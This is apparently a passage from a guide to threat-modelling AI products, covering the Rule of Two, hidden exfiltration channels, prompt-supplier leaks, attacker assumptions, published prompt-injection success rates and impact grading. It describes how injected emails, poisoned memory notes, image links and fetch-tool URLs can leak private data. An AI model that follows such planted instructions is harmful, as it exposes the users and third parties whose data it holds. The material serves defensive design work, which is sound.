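The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as messages, so the rule is relevant to tool abuse, which the trifecta leaves out. But an agent can satisfy the rule and still be open to tool abuse. Suppose the museum from the earlier example lets its chatbot update the public events page from emails that partner venues send in. The chatbot now has two of the three properties, because it reads untrusted text and makes changes but has no access to private data or sensitive systems. The rule therefore permits it to run unsupervised, and a stranger's email could get it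 to cancel every event on the page. The tool abuse row still applies, though the harm would probably be modest, which is a reason to grade it low or medium.

The rule is therefore a sensible limit for designers but a poor test for removing rows from the matrix. Developers can also miscount. If the bicycle assistant could only look up bookings, a developer might count untrusted input and private data, then stop at two because there is no email tool. But the reply to the customer is also external communication, so the correct count is three.

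OWASP's questions about agents are less of a formula, because the answers don't produce a verdict. They cover actions, untrusted data and ways to send data out, as well as what harm the actions could do. They also cover whether the system uses external services and whether it uses memory to keep context and plans. Neither Willison nor Meta lists external services or memory as a condition.

An assistant with memory can meet the three conditions over several days. On Monday, the property manager's assistant reads a stranger's email and saves the stranger's instruction in a note about a tenant. On Thursday, a staff member opens a new session and asks about the same tenant. Nobody has sent an email that day, so a team applying the Rule of Two to Thursday's session might count only private data and the ability to send messages. But the assistant reads the note and follows the instruction. If untrusted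 text could have influenced a stored note, the team should count that note as untrusted input in every session where the assistant reads it.

### Hidden outbound channels and sensitive membership

Most mistakes about exfiltration concern the outbound channel. OWASP asks whether an action can send data to where an adversary can see it. It notes under the question that an image link in the output can carry private data to the attacker's server, so the answer may be yes even for a document assistant with no tools, though its developers would naturally answer no. Researchers used an image this way in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. OWASP states that a retrieval system with access to sensitive documents and a visible link in its output already has what the attack requires.

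An image can leak data as soon as the output is displayed, because it loads automatically. An ordinary link leaks data only when it is opened, but some messaging apps automatically fetch a preview of every link in a conversation. The team therefore needs to check every place where the output will appear, including notification emails, staff dashboards and any chat app that employees might connect later. A product that shows customers plain text may load images from the same output when it is shown to the people who review complaints.

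Tools that only read can also send data out. Suppose the property manager's office removes the email tool, turns off images and links, and gives the assistant a read-only tool for opening web pages so that it can check local rents. A stranger could still send an email telling the assistant to open a page on the stranger's website and to put a tenant's account number at the end of the address. To fetch the page, the tool has to send that address to the stranger's server, which records it even if the page doesn't exist.

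Search tools are less clear-cut because the risk depends on who receives the query. A query to a public search engine goes to the company that runs it. An attacker would see it only if they could read that company's records, or if the tool then opened a page the attacker controls. A search of the office's own files, on its own server, sends nothing outside. Labels such as "read-only" describe what a tool can change, so the team should also ask who can see each tool's requests and whether the model can choose what goes into them. If the model can only pick from a fixed list of websites, and an attacker can't read the logs of any of them, the model can't use the tool to send data to the attacker.

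Membership inference is a hard case for the condition about non-public data. An attacker enters a particular person's details into a model and studies the output to find out whether that person was in the training data. This can work because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. OWASP says that this matters only if being in the training set is itself sensitive, and gives the example of a model that predicts criminal careers from the histories of known criminals. Finding out that someone is in that set reveals that they are a convicted or alleged criminal.

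Even an ordinary product can expose people through their presence in its training data. Imagine an addiction clinic that trains a model to predict missed appointments, using only age, postcode and travel distance. A neighbor could know all three facts about someone, but anyone who learns that a person's record is in the data also learns that the person is a patient of the clinic. The team should therefore ask both what each record contains and what having a record reveals. According to OWASP, membership inference (working out whether someone's record was in the training data) is usually a low or non-existent risk for generative models, so the second question matters mostly for models that predict or classify.

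### Leaks at the model supplier

A product with no tools, images or links still sends its prompts to whoever runs the model. OWASP notes that a hosted model needs its input in clear text, so the customer's data is readable outside the customer's systems. An attacker who breaks into the supplier's systems can read it without influencing the model.

To test what happens to prompts after they leave the customer, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, decoy secrets that expose anyone who uses them (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The team reports finding three breached providers, stolen prompts, and providers that ignored Zero Data Retention settings, which are meant to stop a provider from routinely storing prompts and answers after it has processed a request.

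Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of fake AWS keys that belonged to an empty account. When someone tried to log in with a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). The team sent the prompts between July and November 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Dragos*). The earliest break-in was in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about theirs until Dragos contacted them.

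A fuller Chinese account, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), describes three kinds of exposure. First, thieves stole prompts from three breached providers. At one, they took everything the researchers sent during several short periods, and someone tested some of the stolen keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen prompts included some marked for Zero Data Retention. Second, the researchers found markets where the cheapest bidder handles each request. Some sellers there appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who could log customers' prompts and tried to get into the researchers' test servers. Third, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems collected web addresses from more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those with a privacy setting.

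Dragos sells security services, so it has an interest in its findings, and they are harder to check because it did not name the breached providers. Other companies' actions support its account. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many model providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers after its own investigations. It also withdrew Zero Data Retention eligibility from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution, and reported no breach of its own systems. It lists notices from providers, including one from Together about "prompt leakage for requests in June and July of 2026".

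Three breaches is a minimum, because a thief who copies a prompt and never tries the key leaves no trace. We can't use the count to estimate how likely a break-in is at any particular supplier. The breaches do show that the threat is real and that a privacy setting can't make a precondition false. Zero Data Retention limits what a provider keeps, but an intruder can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it. The setting is a control, so it belongs in the matrix's decision column.

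More companies may also be involved than the contract suggests. According to the Chinese account, requests through an aggregator such as OpenRouter often pass through more than one intermediary, and each can see the whole prompt and answer. OpenRouter is still checking network paths to find out where providers may be forwarding requests to others. A team that plans to use an aggregator should ask for a list of the companies that will handle its prompts, and treat them as unknown until it has one.

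For the bicycle company, this means data exfiltration will still apply after it limits the booking lookup to each customer's own bookings. Customers will no longer be able to get each other's phone numbers, but every lookup will still send a phone number to the supplier. The assistant doesn't need the phone number, so removing it from the lookup would help with both problems. The museum's chatbot could also send personal data to the supplier, though the risk is smaller. Its profile lists no non-public data, and the museum gives it none, but a teacher planning a class visit might type in a pupil's name and medical needs.

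Running the model on the company's own servers removes the threats that come through an outside supplier, but makes the company responsible for keeping intruders out. OWASP calls this the safest option for data that a team can't risk sending out, but adds that a supplier may protect its systems better than the customer could.

### When prompt injection "remains theoretical"

OWASP gives an example of a threat that a team can leave untreated. An agent that uses an LLM is theoretically vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. But if the team is only worried about company data leaking, and the system has no way to send data to an attacker, OWASP says the threat "remains theoretical".

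The reasoning is valid because, without an outbound channel, injected text can't send data to the attacker, even if it takes over the model completely. The argument is also useful because it shows that a team can stop this attack without detecting it. But both of its assumptions are rarely true.

A hypothetical law firm plans to build an assistant that summarizes contracts. The assistant reads the firm's confidential notes on its negotiating position and drafts sent by the other side's lawyers. It has no tools, and it displays plain text to the lawyer who asked. An instruction hidden in a draft could get the model to repeat the notes, but only the firm's own lawyer would see them. If the firm's only concern about such injections is that the other side could obtain its notes, it doesn't need to defend against them.

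But a hidden instruction could also tell the model to leave a penalty clause out of the summary, and the lawyer might then advise the client to sign. No data would leave the firm, but the harm could be much greater than if the other side had read the notes. The firm's "only concern" was too narrow, an easy mistake when a team starts from the attack and asks what it fears most. Going through the matrix row by row makes this mistake less likely, because the team has to consider harmful or false output separately.

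The assumption that no data can leave the system is just as fragile. OWASP's example of a way to send data out is email, but the same page also describes leaks through image links. The law firm's lawyers may paste summaries into a chat app that previews links, and a later version of the assistant may look up case law online. The notes also go to the model's supplier with every prompt, so the data exfiltration row applies even if injected text has no way to send data out. The firm can't mark the row "does not apply", though it can write "no outbound channel for injected text" in the reason column.

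### What to check before striking out a row

The team should strike out a threat only when it can point to the part of the design that makes one of the threat's preconditions false. If the team strikes out a threat that does apply, the threat gets no grade and no control, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. This is worse than keeping a threat that doesn't apply, which leads to some extra discussion and perhaps an unnecessary control.

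Several reasons sound convincing and turn out to be incomplete. The checks below draw mostly on OWASP's questions about retrieval systems.

| Reason in the first draft | What to check |
|---|---|
| "It can't send anything" | Every request that a tool makes, every screen that shows output, and every company that handles the prompts |
| "Only employees use it" | Whether the files, tickets or emails it reads contain text from outsiders |
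| "It retrieves only what the user may see" | Whether the search index enforces each user's permissions, and what happens if the permission check fails |
| "We deleted the sensitive documents" | Whether their passages have also gone from the index and from saved answers |
| "Only engineers can change the documents" | Which accounts can write to the index directly |
| "The system prompt forbids it" | Nothing further: this is no reason to strike out a row |

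The permissions entry deserves the most attention, because an AI product can expose files that are secure in their original system. OWASP notes that search indexes for AI products rarely enforce the same permissions as the documents' original system. An employee who can't open the salary folder may be able to learn what is in it by asking the assistant. Even if the index has correct permissions, an attacker can get around them by causing an outage if the product skips the check when the permission service is down. The design should state that the product returns nothing while the service is down.

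Before there is working software to test, a team can check that the specification contains the limit, that ordinary software or an account's permissions will enforce it, and that the person responsible for that part agrees. If the specification doesn't include the limit, the answer is "not yet known", even if everyone remembers deciding on it.

Every "does not apply" needs a written reason. The reason should name the false precondition for each way the threat could come about, the part of the design that keeps it false, and the changes that would make it true. The bicycle company's first matrix had a short version for poisoned stored data. A fuller one would be:

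> This threat does not apply because customers cannot write to anything the assistant relies on later. Only staff accounts can edit help articles (see the permissions list). The booking fields the assistant reads are a phone number, dates and a station from a fixed list (see the database design). The assistant has no memory. We should reassess this if we add memory or a notes field, or if support staff start copying text from chats into help articles.

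Someone who wasn't at the meeting can check each of these sentences. The last one also records a route that the short version missed. Support staff may want to reuse good answers from past chats, and a customer could then get text into a help article without permission to edit it. For now this is only a possibility, because the company hasn't decided whether staff will read chats. If it decides they will, the team should either forbid copying from chats or mark the row as applicable.

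## The attacker to assume: skilled, adaptive and persistent

How bad a threat could be depends on the attacker the team has in mind. A bored customer who types one rude message into the bicycle company's chat will probably get a polite refusal, but someone who works on the same chat for a month could extract 40,000 phone numbers. If two colleagues picture different attackers, they will grade the same row differently and may not realize why. The team should therefore agree on one attacker before grading and use it for every row.

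### What the attacker can and can't do

The definition below is a working convention. It lists abilities instead of types of people, such as "hackers" or "competitors", because a team can check its design against each ability.

| The attacker has | What this means |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the design | They know which model the product uses, its system prompt, its tools and their limits |
| Many attempts | They can try as often as the product's software allows, from as many accounts as one person can open |
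| Adaptation | They read each refusal and change the next attempt |
| Patience | They can spread the work over months, or plant text and wait for the product to read it |
| A way to plant text | They can write to every channel that the product profile lists as open to outsiders |

Unless the team says otherwise, the attacker does not have insider access (the ability to change the product's code, prompt or permissions), stolen credentials, or physical access to the company's devices.

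Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows a system's design. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the machinery. The rule suits AI products because system prompts leak so easily. According to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news report, a well-known jailbreaker extracted the full instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, little more than two hours after the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, the model it runs on. The instructions came to 953,659 characters and included definitions of 128 tools. Anthropic is one of the largest AI companies, so a small company shouldn't expect to keep its own prompt secret for longer.

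The number of attempts matters even when the attacker doesn't have to trick the model. Suppose the bicycle company's booking numbers run in sequence. A script that asks the assistant about one booking every ten seconds would cover 40,000 bookings in less than five days. If the company capped each customer at 50 messages a day, one account would need 800 days, but 100 accounts would need eight. The cap is worth having, but it limits the attacker only if opening accounts is difficult.

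Adaptation can matter as much as the number of attempts. When the security company Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

The exclusions keep the grades informative. Someone who already has the database administrator's password doesn't need the chatbot, so an attacker with that password would make the worst case equally bad for every design. But some products need an exception:

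- In a product for employees, an ordinary employee account counts as a user account, so the attacker has one. The excluded insider is someone who can change the product itself.
- If the product runs on customers' own phones, the attacker can buy a phone and study it at home.
- If one staff login opens everything, as in the property manager's office, the team should consider adding a stolen password.

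The team should treat a break-in at the model's supplier as possible, even though the attacker has no access to the company's own servers. The thefts of prompts that Dragos found in 2026 took place at suppliers, where the company has no control.

### Graded scales of attackers

Some security guidance describes several attackers of increasing strength. The best-known scale for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report on how AI laboratories could prevent theft of their models. The scale grades attacks by the resources behind them.

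| RAND's category | Typical attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| OC5 | Top state agency, in a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

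The attacker in this matrix is closest to OC2, with more time. A scale like RAND's helps a laboratory decide how much to spend on guarding a file that a foreign government might want. It is less useful for most AI products, because their exposure depends heavily on who can get text to the model. An amateur can email the property manager's office, and the assistant will read the email. Even a state agency with a thousand staff and years to spend could not get bank details from the museum's chatbot, because the chatbot has none. Tiers defined by budget also go out of date as AI models take over parts of a professional's work, so a tier set in 2024 may understate what an amateur can do now.

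A team whose product would interest a government, such as an assistant for diplomats, should name a higher tier of attacker and assume that attacker has stolen passwords and help from insiders.

### How often attacks succeed

Some AI developers measure how often prompt injection works against their models and publish the results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. They may report the share of individual attempts that succeed, or the share of test scenarios in which at least one of a set number of attempts succeeds. The same test can produce a tiny figure on the first measure and an alarming one on the second.

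VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had very different success rates in two settings. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, they had succeeded in 57.1% of cases by then.

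The later figures below come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1. "Probes" scan incoming text for injected instructions. "Auto mode" combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

| Model and card | Setting | Safeguards | Tries per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
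| Opus 5, July | Computer use | None | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Computer use | None | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 5, July | Browser | None | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 5, July | Browser | Auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Browser | None | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Browser | Auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Opus 5, September | Coding, earlier attacker | None | 200 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
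| Opus 5, September | Coding, stronger attacker | None | 200 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Coding, stronger attacker | None | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Coding, stronger attacker | Probes | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The computer-use and browser results show real progress, while the coding results show how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade for these tests, then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. Against the same model, on the same 40 scenarios, the success rate rose from under 3% to over 90%. By September, these results had undercut any conclusion from the February figures that coding was the safe setting.

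Gray Swan trained both attackers on the scenarios it used for the coding test, which helps them. Some requests also never reached the model being tested, because an older model may answer when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content blocks a request. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 by the stronger attacker came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. With Opus 5, some attacks also succeeded on requests it answered itself. A customer who rents a model with this arrangement is exposed to the weaknesses of both models, so the team should ask its supplier which models might answer.

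Gray Swan also runs a test for comparing developers, using attacks that people devised in public competitions. On the July version, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Gray Swan then enlarged the test from 28 scenarios to 37, and Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts became 4.8%. On this version, Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result from another developer. Most other models were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and it is unclear whether the other developers' models had extra safeguards.

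Newer models have come out since, so the detailed rates above are for models slightly behind the best on sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

Not every developer has published comparable figures. VentureBeat compared models from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection success rates for four settings and showed how they rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, and Google gave none. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that failure rates were low for attacks made directly through chat and higher for attacks made through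 tools and outside content. A team comparing suppliers should ask each for rates by setting and by number of attempts.

### What repetition does to a success rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. The chance that one attempt fails is 1−*p*, and the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1−*p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

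1 − (1−*p*)^*k*

With *p* at 17.8%, the formula gives the attacker an 86% chance of success after ten attempts and 98% after 20. By 200 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly succeed, but the measured figure for Opus 4.6 was only 78.6%. The formula also overestimates the success rate for other models. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports an earlier Gray Swan test.

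| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The main reason is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. If Opus 4.6 was tested on the same number, three scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. An overall average of 17.8% then means that about 23% of attempts succeeded in the other 11, and at that rate an attacker would almost certainly succeed in all 11 within 200 tries. Two groups of scenarios, one weak and one resistant, are therefore enough to produce the measured result.

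The 57.1% with safeguards fits the same pattern, since it equals eight out of 14. On this reading, the safeguards protected three more scenarios for at least 200 attempts and left eight that a persistent attacker could still break.

A team therefore can't use an average rate to predict what will happen to its own product. The product might resemble the resistant scenarios, or an attacker might break it within an afternoon. The team can't test the product before building it, so the prudent assumption is that it belongs to the weak group.

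### Why 15 attempts can't stand in for 1,000

The 2.0% figure covers only the first 15 attempts. Whether it would stay at about 2% if an attacker kept trying depends on facts that the test doesn't measure.

If all the scenarios are equally difficult and the attempts are independent, a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts means that each attempt has about a 0.135% chance of success. The formula then gives 74% within 1,000 attempts. If instead one scenario in 50 is weak and attacks on the rest never succeed, the attacker still succeeds in only 2% of scenarios after 1,000 attempts. Both assumptions fit the 15-attempt figure, but their results at 1,000 attempts differ by a factor of 37.

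Anthropic's September card puts Opus 5's rate at 0.4% for one attempt, 3.6% for ten and 4.8% for 15. Each extra attempt added about 0.36 percentage points up to the tenth and 0.24 after that, so the rate was rising more slowly but hadn't levelled off. Opus 4.5's rate rose from 33.6% at ten attempts to 63% at 100.

The test also can't measure what an adaptive attacker would achieve with 1,000 attempts. The July version had 1,130 fixed attacks for 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario. A real attacker who had used up 40 known attacks would write new ones based on the refusals. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist everything in the set and still fail against something new. Even the 74% therefore isn't an upper limit, because the formula doesn't account for an attacker who learns.

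### Is this attacker too strong for a small product?

One objection is that nobody will spend a month attacking a bicycle-hire chatbot. A company that plans for such an attacker may drop useful features or buy protection it doesn't need, and leave ordinary bugs unfixed. OWASP's advice to ask what an attacker would gain seems to support this objection. Anthropic also calls the attacker in its coding and computer-use tests "deliberately permissive", because real attackers usually don't know the target system in advance and risk detection with each attempt.

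These points about likelihood are good but weaker than they seem, because an attacker can practice somewhere else. The bicycle company rents its model, so anyone can rent the same one, give it a similar prompt and two imitation tools, and experiment without the company seeing any messages. Attacks also carry over from one model to another. For the browser tests in the September card, Anthropic developed attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and some of them still worked on newer models when those ran without safeguards.

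Before building, the team should identify which log would record 1,000 odd messages, what would trigger an alert and who would read it. If these details aren't in the specification, the team can't count on detecting an attacker. Indirect injection is even harder to notice, because the attempts may arrive as ordinary email over several months.

Automation has also made persistence easy. In the coding tests, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 attempts for every model and setting tested, without anyone having to type them. Anthropic wrote when it released Opus 4.5 that human researchers still consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. That limits what automation can do for an unskilled attacker, but once a skilled person has found an attack, a machine can repeat it against many targets. Anthropic's September card gives the example of one malicious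 email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could affect every vulnerable agent that summarizes it. The property manager's office could therefore be attacked by someone who has never heard of it.

Asking what an attacker would gain is still useful because it can reveal attackers the team hadn't considered. For example, a violent former partner might want to know where a particular customer of the bicycle company will pick up a bicycle on Saturday, even though the staff might think nobody wants a list of hire dates. With about 60 future bookings, that person would need luck or a little patience, but no technical skill. The question is much less reliable for ruling attackers out, as in OWASP's case of the patient with painted skin.

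Over-defense is a problem, but assuming a strong attacker doesn't have to cause it. The museum can assume the same attacker as a bank. After months of work, the attacker gets the museum's chatbot to write something embarrassing, takes a screenshot and perhaps runs up the museum's bill. The museum can grade those outcomes as modest and accept them or fix them cheaply. Over-defense happens when a team goes straight from "someone could do this" to "we must prevent it", without asking how bad it would be. Once the team has graded the impact, the attacker's motive and the effort required can help it decide which of two equally serious rows to deal with first.

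### Whether near-zero rates justify a weaker attacker

The strongest case for relaxing the assumption comes from tests of browser-based prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls a zero attack success rate across 129 scenarios "a big deal", because OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved. Fable 5.1 then repeated the result across 110 scenarios. If injection no longer works, a team might reasonably ask why it should still plan for attackers who keep trying for a month.

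The zero is impressive, but as The Decoder points out, it requires auto mode, and without any safeguards the rate for Opus 5 was 3.7%. Auto mode belongs to Anthropic's own products, so a company that rents only the model and builds its own assistant can't assume it has the same protection. Each scenario also allowed just ten attempts, and the attacks in the September test came from earlier work against an older model. An attacker who studied auto mode and kept changing their approach might do better, and we can't tell how much better from ten prepared attempts.

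When a test finds no successes in *n* independent trials, the true rate could also still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For 129 scenarios, that is 2.3%. So even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what people do with a browser agent, and attackers had only ten prepared tries each, up to one situation in 43 might be vulnerable. In 2025, Anthropic described a 1% success rate as still a "meaningful risk". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

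The coding results are another reason for caution, because they show what a better attacker can do. Even with probes switched on, the stronger version of Shade broke 36 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and all 40 against Opus 5. The laboratory conditions favored the attacker, but a product may stay in use for years, and attackers' tools will improve in that time. The company may also switch to a cheaper model, and most of the other developers' models in Gray Swan's test were at least 24 times as likely as Fable 5.1 to be breached within 15 attempts.

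So the 2026 rates don't justify assuming a weaker attacker when a team grades the worst case. They do indicate that some attacks are less likely, which matters when the team chooses a supplier or judges the residual risk (the risk left after its controls are in place). The rates also cover only injection, and the bicycle company's booking lookup would give out other customers' phone numbers without it.

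## Grading worst-case impact from low to critical

After choosing an attacker, the team can work out how much harm the design would allow that attacker to do. The grade assumes that the attack has already worked. The procedure has four steps:

1. Suppose the attack has succeeded. If the route runs through the model, the attacker now chooses every word the model writes and every tool call it makes.
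2. Go through the product profile and list everything the attacker could read or change.
3. Apply the limits that would still hold, and put numbers on what remains, such as records, people or dollars.
4. Grade the worst item on the list, and write it beside the grade.

The worst item on the bicycle company's list for data exfiltration is the data on 40,000 past customers, so that row is critical even if the help articles are harmless. If one attacker could do several harms of the same kind in one campaign, they count as a single item. Moving one booking is trivial, but the company has to grade all 60 moved bookings together, so tool abuse is medium.

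Averaging the items would hide the worst one. OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology, written for testers of ordinary applications, scores technical impact on four factors, each from 0 to 9, and its formal version averages them. Suppose an attacker copies every record in a system but does almost no damage to the data or the service and leaves a full trail. Confidentiality scores 9 and the other three factors get their lowest listed score of 1, so the average is 3, the bottom of the medium band. In OWASP's worked example, a privacy score for hundreds of people's personal information is averaged into a business impact of 2.25, which is low. OWASP also allows an informal version that is much closer to grading the worst item, because the tester looks for the factors that drive the result.

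### The four grades

The table gives anchors for each grade. A threat gets the highest grade that any line supports.

| | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In short | A nuisance that staff undo at once | Limited, reversible harm | Exposure of sensitive data, or harm that is hard to undo | Irreversible or large-scale harm |
| Data that leaks | Public or trivial | Internal but not sensitive, such as a staff rota | Sensitive, such as bank details or a person's movements | Data that endangers lives or opens many other systems, such as an informant's name or an administrator's password |
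| People whose sensitive data leaks or who suffer a real loss | None | Up to 100 | Up to 10,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Money lost | Up to $100 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 | More than $100,000 |
| Time to reverse | Minutes | Days, from records that staff already keep | Weeks, or only in part | Never, for something people depend on |
| Physical harm | None | Brief discomfort | Injury that heals | Death or lasting injury |

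The team should grade a leak by what data it exposes and how many people it affects. The reversal line is for changes to records, money and physical things. No leak can be reversed, so applying that line to leaks would make even a leaked staff rota critical.

The anchors are a working convention, and the figures are invented for a small company. Each team should set its own, because a loss of $100,000 would close some companies and barely affect others. OWASP's financial anchors allow for this by ranging from less than the cost of fixing the flaw, through effects on annual profit, to bankruptcy. OWASP also recommends tailoring the factors, for example by adding loss of life for a military application, and adjusting the scores until they match a team of experts' ratings.

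A company may already have data classes that suit this grading. *Templates*, from the OWASP MAESTRO Playbook for threat modeling AI agents, classifies data as public, internal, confidential or restricted. Disclosure of restricted data would have severe regulatory or safety consequences. A team could match these classes to the four impact grades, then adjust for the number of people affected.

A company's size is a good reason to raise the money thresholds, but not the others. A bank with ten million customers might see 10,000 leaked records as a tiny share, but each of those people is as exposed as a customer of the bicycle company. The team should agree on the thresholds before grading any rows. Otherwise, someone who wants to keep a feature can argue for a higher threshold instead of a safer design.

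### Limits that lower a grade

A limit lowers a grade only if it would hold while the attacker controlled the model. Limits in ordinary software or in an account's permissions can meet this condition, but a limit that depends on the model behaving as intended can't, because the first step of grading assumes that the attacker already controls the model.

| Limit | Does it lower the grade? | Reason |
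|---|---|---|
| The payment system rejects refunds above $200 | Yes | The model can't change the payment system's code |
| The product's account can't open the salary files | Yes | The model has no salaries to disclose |
| The model account is prepaid, with no automatic top-up | Yes | Spending stops when the balance runs out |
| Staff keep backups that the product can't alter | Yes, for changes to records | Staff can restore what the attacker changed |
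| A person approves each action | Sometimes | The approver must be someone other than the requester, and must see the action itself, not the model's description of it |
| The supplier trained the model to refuse | No | A persistent attacker may get past the training |
| The system prompt forbids the action | No | Injected text can override the prompt |
| A filter looks for injected instructions | No | The filter makes success rarer, but a success does as much harm as before |

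Training, prompts and filters are still worth having because they make attacks less likely to succeed, and they belong in the decision column. Human approval is the hardest entry to judge, because a clerk who has to review hundreds of requests a day may soon approve them all without reading them. If the team can't say how long the approver will have for each request, it should grade the row as if nobody were checking.

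The first grade covers the design as specified, including any limit that the specification assigns to particular software. The team can then record a second grade for what would remain after the control in the decision column. *Templates* calls these levels inherent and residual risk, and the residual level accounts for whether developers have implemented the control. This matters because a planned control can easily be dropped from a project while the lower grade stays in the table.

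Giving partial credit for weak controls causes a different problem, as OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) shows. AIVSS scores flaws in AI agents out of 10, then multiplies the score by 0.67 if the controls are strong. Strong controls have been validated, can be enforced consistently and, where applicable, fail closed, which means they block the action if they break. Partial controls still lower the score, with a multiplier of 0.83, even if nobody can reliably enforce them.

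The highest possible score with partial controls is therefore 8.3. The critical band starts at 9.0, so an unreliable control is enough to keep any flaw out of it. Even a strong control can't lower the score by more than a third. OWASP calls that floor provisional and set it because it judges that no mitigation can remove all the risk an agent adds. That may be reasonable for an agent's behavior in general, but some controls reduce a specific risk by far more. If the bicycle company removes phone numbers from the lookup, an attacker who controls the model can't get any through it.

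### An invented calculation for a refund agent

An invented online shop plans an agent that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds. The payment system will reject any refund above $200, and any refund after the 300th in a day. Staff compare refunds with the accounts every five days, so an attack could run for that long before anyone notices. An attacker who controlled the agent could take:

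$200 per refund × 300 refunds a day × 5 days = $300,000

By the thresholds above, this impact is critical. The calculation is valid only because the payment system enforces the 300-refund limit. If 300 were just the number of refunds the shop expected on a busy day, an attacker could exceed it and the loss would have no upper bound.

Halving any of the three factors halves the exposure, so the choice of which to reduce depends on the drawbacks of each change. Suppose the shop makes up to 250 genuine refunds on a busy day, worth about $8,500 in total, and 20 of them are for more than $100.

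| Change | Exposure | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cap each refund at $100 instead of $200 | $150,000 | Staff handle up to 20 refunds a day by hand |
| Allow 150 refunds a day instead of 300 | $150,000 | Up to 100 customers wait on a busy day |
| Notice after one day instead of five | $60,000 | Someone spends ten minutes a day checking refunds |

The time to notice is the easiest factor to change, and shortening it has the largest effect, lowering the grade to high. But a daily check relies on one person, who may be ill or on holiday. The shop can turn the check into a firm limit by having the payment system hold all refunds each morning until the finance manager releases them. If nobody checks, no refunds go out to attackers or to customers.

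The shop could also cap total refunds at $10,000 a day. The design allows $60,000, but the shop never needs to refund much more than $8,500, so the cap would inconvenience very few customers. Together with the morning release, it would reduce the exposure to $10,000, which is graded medium.

This still assumes the attacker takes enough in a day for the finance manager to notice. A patient attacker might take only $1,000 a day, in five refunds hidden among the genuine ones. The daily total would look normal, so the finance manager would release the refunds every morning, and after 300 days the loss would again be $300,000. The medium grade is therefore justified only if the shop checks individual refunds as well as the total. For example, the payment system could pay each refund only after the warehouse has scanned the returned goods.

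### Whether likelihood should affect the grade

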